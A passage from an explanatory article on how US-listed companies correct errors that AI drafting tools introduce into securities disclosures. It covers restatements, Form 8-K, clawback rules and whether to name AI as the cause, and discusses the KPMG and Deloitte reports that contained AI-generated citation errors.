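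KPMG's findings differ from those of a 2025 Financial Executives International poll, in which a little over 40% of attendees said they used generative AI to help prepare external reports. The two groups may differ, but the questions were also different. An accountant who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph of an external report is using AI for external reporting, but the accountant's employer may still truthfully say that it doesn't allow AI in its core reporting process.

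Companies state each quarter whether their disclosure controls are effective, but usually in standard wording that doesn't mention drafting tools. They must also disclose changes that materially affect internal control over financial reporting, but adopting a tool that drafts only MD&A will rarely count as one. As of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have brought a public case over a company's controls on machine-drafted text.

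## Correcting an error after release

In the cash-flow example, suppose an analyst emails investor relations on Wednesday 18 November, a few days after the share sale, to ask why MD&A gives operating cash flow of $142 million when the cash flow statement shows $124 million. Anyone at the company who repeats the higher figure after that may be doing so knowingly or recklessly, which could make the repetition fraud even though the original mistake was not. The company should stop using the figure, postpone any sale or buyback of shares and bar insiders from trading. It shouldn't answer the analyst privately, because that could breach Regulation FD.

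### Finding every copy

A search for "142" will find the figure in the release, the script and the MD&A, but it will miss statements derived from it, such as "up 8%" and "stronger cash generation". It will also miss free cash flow, a non-GAAP measure that usually subtracts capital spending from operating cash flow. If the company spent $60 million on equipment, the release will show free cash flow of $82 million instead of $64 million. Errors also carry into totals. According to Reviewed (2007), Kodak corrected its second-quarter loss from $135 million to $152 million about a week after its earnings release, and its half-year loss was wrong by the same $17 million.

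The incorrect figure may also appear in the slides, the recording of the earnings call, the investor website, a certificate sent to lenders and any prospectus that incorporates the 10-Q. Staff need to remove it from the drafting tool's source folder as well. Otherwise the model may use this year's text next autumn and report a change from the incorrect $142 million.

Errors tend to cluster in the same draft, as the investment memos showed, so the team should tie out the remaining claims again, which can take days. Finance can confirm the cash-flow figure against the ledger in minutes, so the company can correct that figure after the market closes on 18 November and say that it is still reviewing the rest.

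### Choosing the correction

The right correction depends on where the error is and whether it is material.

| Error | Usual correction | Restatement? |
|---|---|---|
| In the release or script, before the 10-Q is out | Corrected release on Form 8-K, and the right figure in the 10-Q | No |
| In MD&A or risk factors, material | Corrected release and an amended report | No |
| In MD&A or risk factors, immaterial | Correction in the next report | No |
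| Only in the XBRL data, material | Amendment with corrected data | No |
| In the financial statements, material | Form 8-K under Item 4.02, then restated financial statements | Yes, "Big R" |
| In the financial statements, immaterial then, but material to this period if corrected or left alone | Revised earlier figures in the current report | Yes, "little r" |
| In the financial statements, immaterial either way | Adjustment in the current period | No |

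In *Assessing Materiality* (2022), staff of the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant reject several arguments that companies have made for calling an error immaterial. One is that other companies made the same error. A company should expect the same answer if its language model makes a mistake that affects all the companies using it. Another is that the error was unintentional, so a company would not be able to call an error immaterial because its model made it by accident. The staff also reject the argument that a second error cancels out the first. They were writing about financial statements, but the legal test for MD&A is the same.

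The cash-flow error is very probably material, so the company shouldn't wait for the next report to correct it. It should publish a corrected release, furnish it on Form 8-K and file an amended 10-Q with the full corrected MD&A and new certificates from the chief executive and chief financial officer. The amendment doesn't remove the Section 11 claims of buyers in the share sale, but it protects the company against claims from people who buy after the correction.

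Item 4.02 of Form 8-K doesn't apply here because this company's cash flow statement was correct. The item requires a company to warn investors when it concludes that they should no longer rely on its past financial statements because of an error in them. SEC staff guidance also excludes errors that are only in the XBRL data or in pro forma figures, which show results as if a transaction had happened earlier.

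A single calculation error in the financial statements can lead a company to restate them. edgar.tools' *CEA Industries restates quarterly results for errors in earnings-per-share calculation* (2026) describes how the company miscounted its average number of shares, which made earnings per share wrong by between $0.08 and $4.26. Net income, revenue and cash flow were unaffected. CEA still concluded on 11 June 2026 that investors should not rely on two quarters' statements, and planned to file amended 10-Qs.

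The company must file the Item 4.02 report within four business days after the board, a board committee or an authorised officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on previously issued financial statements, not within four days after someone finds the error. SEC (2017) staff guidance lets a company report most events in a 10-Q or 10-K filed within those four days instead of an 8-K, but not this one. When the SEC expanded Form 8-K in 2004, it provided that failing to file certain reports, including this one, would not by itself violate Rule 10b-5. The SEC can still enforce the filing requirement, and the protection doesn't cover false statements in a report the company files.

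Companies listed in the UK or EU generally have to announce inside information as soon as possible, so they can't wait four days to announce a material correction.

### If someone finds the error before the 10-Q is filed

Suppose instead that a member of the finance team notices the swapped digits on Thursday 29 October, the day after the call and the day before the company files its 10-Q. The team corrects the MD&A, and the company publishes a corrected release that evening. It could publish only the 10-Q with the right figure, but investors who traded on the release might not notice the change. The correction should put both figures side by side:

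> Our release of 27 October misstated operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026. The correct figure is $124 million, not $142 million. Operating cash flow fell 5% from the same period last year. We had reported an increase of 8%.

The wrong figure never enters a registration statement, so the offering buyers lose their $30 million Section 11 claim. Fewer investors who bought on the exchange would have claims, too. The earlier calculation assumed that investors bought 12 million shares on the exchange at prices inflated by $4. If they bought evenly over the 16 trading days from 28 October to 18 November, they bought only 1.5 million of those shares in the first two days. The potential loss then drops from $48 million to $6 million, and those early buyers would still have to prove scienter. The SEC could bring a reporting claim over the original release, but it would have less reason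 to.

A call from an analyst on the morning of 29 October poses a greater Regulation FD problem than an email in November. The $124 million figure isn't public that morning, so the company can't confirm it until it has issued the corrected release.

### Two kinds of restatement and executive pay

A company might have to restate if a model's error reaches its financial statements, whether in a note the model drafted or in a figure an accountant copied into the cash flow statement. In a "Big R" restatement, the company reissues its published statements because the error was material to them. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was immaterial to the earlier statements but would distort the current period if the company either left it in place or corrected it all at once.

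For example, a company with annual profit of about $100 million understates its costs by $3 million a year for four years. Each year's error is only 3% of profit. But charging all $12 million to the fourth year would cut that year's profit by about 12%, so the company revises the earlier years in its next report.

Little r restatements grew from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, according to SEC staff. Better controls may explain part of the rise, but the staff had also seen materiality analyses that seemed biased towards avoiding a Big R restatement. One possible reason they gave was that a restatement can cost executives part of their pay.

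Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted later in 2022, reduces the incentive to choose the smaller kind. It requires listed companies to have a policy for recovering excess incentive pay after either kind of restatement. The policy covers pay that current and former executive officers received in the three completed financial years before the company had to restate, if that pay depended on a financial measure, including the share price. It applies even if nobody was at fault. The amount to recover is

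pay received − pay due on the restated figures

before tax. Suppose a chief financial officer earns $20,000 for each $1 million of annual operating cash flow above $160 million. The company reports $188 million and pays $560,000, then restates to $170 million, on which the bonus would have been $200,000. The officer owes $360,000, including the part that went to the tax authorities. Blaming the language model makes no difference, and the company can't reimburse the officer or pay for insurance against the loss.

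If a restatement results from misconduct, Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act separately lets the SEC require the chief executive and chief financial officer to return bonuses received and profits made from selling company shares in the twelve months after the false statements were first published.

Executives still have an incentive to argue that an error was immaterial both then and now, because that avoids any restatement. Neither rule applies in the original cash-flow example, because the financial statements were correct.

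### From the error to the controls

The 10-Q also stated that the company's disclosure controls were effective at 30 September. Management has to reassess that conclusion before filing the amendment. A single missed error doesn't prove that controls were ineffective, as the SolarWinds ruling showed, but here the wrong figure appeared in three documents and nobody compared any of them with the cash flow statement. If the tie-out procedure didn't require that comparison, or staff routinely skipped it, management should state in the amended 10-Q that the controls were not effective.

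Even if the financial statements were correct, the error may point to a weakness in internal control over financial reporting. The SEC staff tell companies to treat the actual error as only a starting point and to ask how large an error the same weakness could have caused, and they note that a material weakness can exist without a material error. If the company uses the same tool and reviewers for the notes to its accounts, the next swap could be in a note, and management may have to report a material weakness.

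A company must disclose a material weakness publicly, but it has to report a less serious "significant deficiency" only to its audit committee and auditor. To classify the problem as a significant deficiency, the company needs to show that another control, such as a separate check of every note against the ledger, would have caught the error.

### Two reports that consultants had to correct

Two of the best-documented corrections of AI-assisted business documents involve the accounting and consulting firms KPMG and Deloitte. Neither document was a securities filing.

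KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents in October 2025. It withdrew the report in June 2026 after UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that its claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, while 28 had altered titles or false details and 12 were too vague to trace.

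Five of the 45 citations were accurate, but only one of those fully supported KPMG's text. GPTZero found a likely source for 33 of the 45, and 14 of those sources did not support the claim at all. One was a 2019 press release that KPMG cited for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents, although it did not mention AI. Another was about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, where the "agents" were people. GPTZero benefits from such findings because it sells software that checks citations. It inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

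Deloitte's case is better documented because the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released the letters. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that applies automatic penalties to welfare recipients. In August 2025 a journalist passed on an academic's concerns that Deloitte's report cited works that didn't exist. The report also cited an article by the law professor Terry Carney under the wrong title, in support of a position the article argued against. It contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment as well, according to CFO Dive.

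The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte later acknowledged that staff had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes". It said this had probably contributed to the errors. After a review under its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the report and said the report's findings and recommendations were unchanged. It repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

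A finance team could easily make the same mistake. An employee who asks a model to shorten the description of a lawsuit in a 10-Q may think of the job as editing, but the shortened version can misstate what the court decided. Approval to use AI for one task therefore shouldn't cover another, and text that a model has rewritten needs the same tie-out as text it drafted.

Deloitte could settle with one client by refunding part of a fee, but a company may have to compensate thousands of investors for their losses from a false statement. Outsiders are also less likely to catch the company's error. UBS knew how it used AI, and anyone could look up Carney's article, but only the company's own staff and perhaps a few customers would know that revenue in Europe rose because of prices.

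### Whether to say that AI caused the error

No SEC rule specifically requires a company to name the software behind a mistake. An Item 4.02 report must briefly describe the facts behind the conclusion, so it would normally identify the accounting error and not the drafting tool. Naming the tool can prompt questions about every other document the company drafted with it, and it could trigger an AI exclusion in the directors' insurance.

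But a company that gives a cause has to give the true one. "Clerical error" would be misleading if the company knew a model had swapped the digits. Deloitte ran into trouble over a similar omission. It told Australia's finance department that it had advised its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI and asked it to correct the statement in writing. When the client asked for a refund, it also cited Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press (2025) asked whether AI had generated the errors.

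A sensible approach is to name AI as the cause of an error when the cause affects what investors should do. If the company has found one swapped pair of digits and checked everything else, investors need the correct figure and an assurance that the review is complete. If the same tool drafted four earlier reports that nobody has rechecked, investors have reason to know that those reports may also be wrong. In either case, the company should explain that its review failed, since the model's mistake would not have become public if people had caught it.

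The company should be more open with its auditor and audit committee. They have to judge how far the weakness extends, which they can't do without knowing how staff produced the text. SEC rules also prohibit officers and directors from misleading the auditor.

### What self-reporting to the SEC can gain

The SEC gives companies credit for reporting their own violations, but it doesn't promise a particular result. Under its 2001 policy, known as the Seaboard report, it considers whether a company had effective controls beforehand, reported the problem promptly, fixed it and cooperated with investigators. The SEC took no action against Seaboard, a company where a subsidiary's controller had falsified the accounts. In 2023 it settled with View, which makes self-tinting windows, over $28 million of undisclosed warranty liabilities. It didn't fine View, in part because the company had reported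 the problem itself.

A public correction already alerts the SEC, so a separate call adds little if the cash-flow error was an isolated accident that the company fixed within a day. A call is more useful if the company sold shares using the wrong figure, because the SEC could then bring a negligence claim. It is also more useful if the review log shows that someone questioned the number and a colleague closed the comment, because the SEC may learn of the comment from a former employee, and the company would then lose the credit for coming forward first.

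Self-reporting an error to the SEC doesn't protect the company from investor lawsuits. Investors may use whatever it gives the SEC as evidence, and buyers with Section 11 claims can recover from the company however well it cooperated.

### How much investors would learn

Companies rarely identify AI failures in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 21 US-listed companies to 307 incidents, dated 2019 to 2026, in a public database of harm linked to AI. They then searched the 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks that each company filed in the twelve months after an incident. They could identify only four incidents (1.3%) in the filings. Three more appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation.

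For another 278 incidents, the filings discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, and only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. An investor could therefore read that AI products might produce inaccurate output without learning that one already had. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors could be identified in the filings. The incidents that could be identified mostly had large costs or legal consequences, such as the roughly $304 million in charges that Zillow reported when it closed its algorithm-driven house-buying business.

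The researchers stress that an incident missing from SEC filings isn't evidence of a violation, since it may have been immaterial. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, the database relies on media reports, and the search left out earnings calls and press releases that companies didn't submit to the SEC. Most of the incidents concern products and services, so the 1.3% can't be used to estimate how often companies would disclose a drafting error.

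A material drafting error is different in one respect, because the false statement is in the company's own disclosure and the company has to correct it. Investors should then learn that cash flow was $124 million, but may never learn that a model wrote $142 million, because the correction doesn't have to explain how the company drafted the text. CEA's restatement, for instance, attributes the error to the share calculation, and investors can't tell from that description what software, if any, was involved. A search of corrected filings for references to AI would therefore miss some cases.
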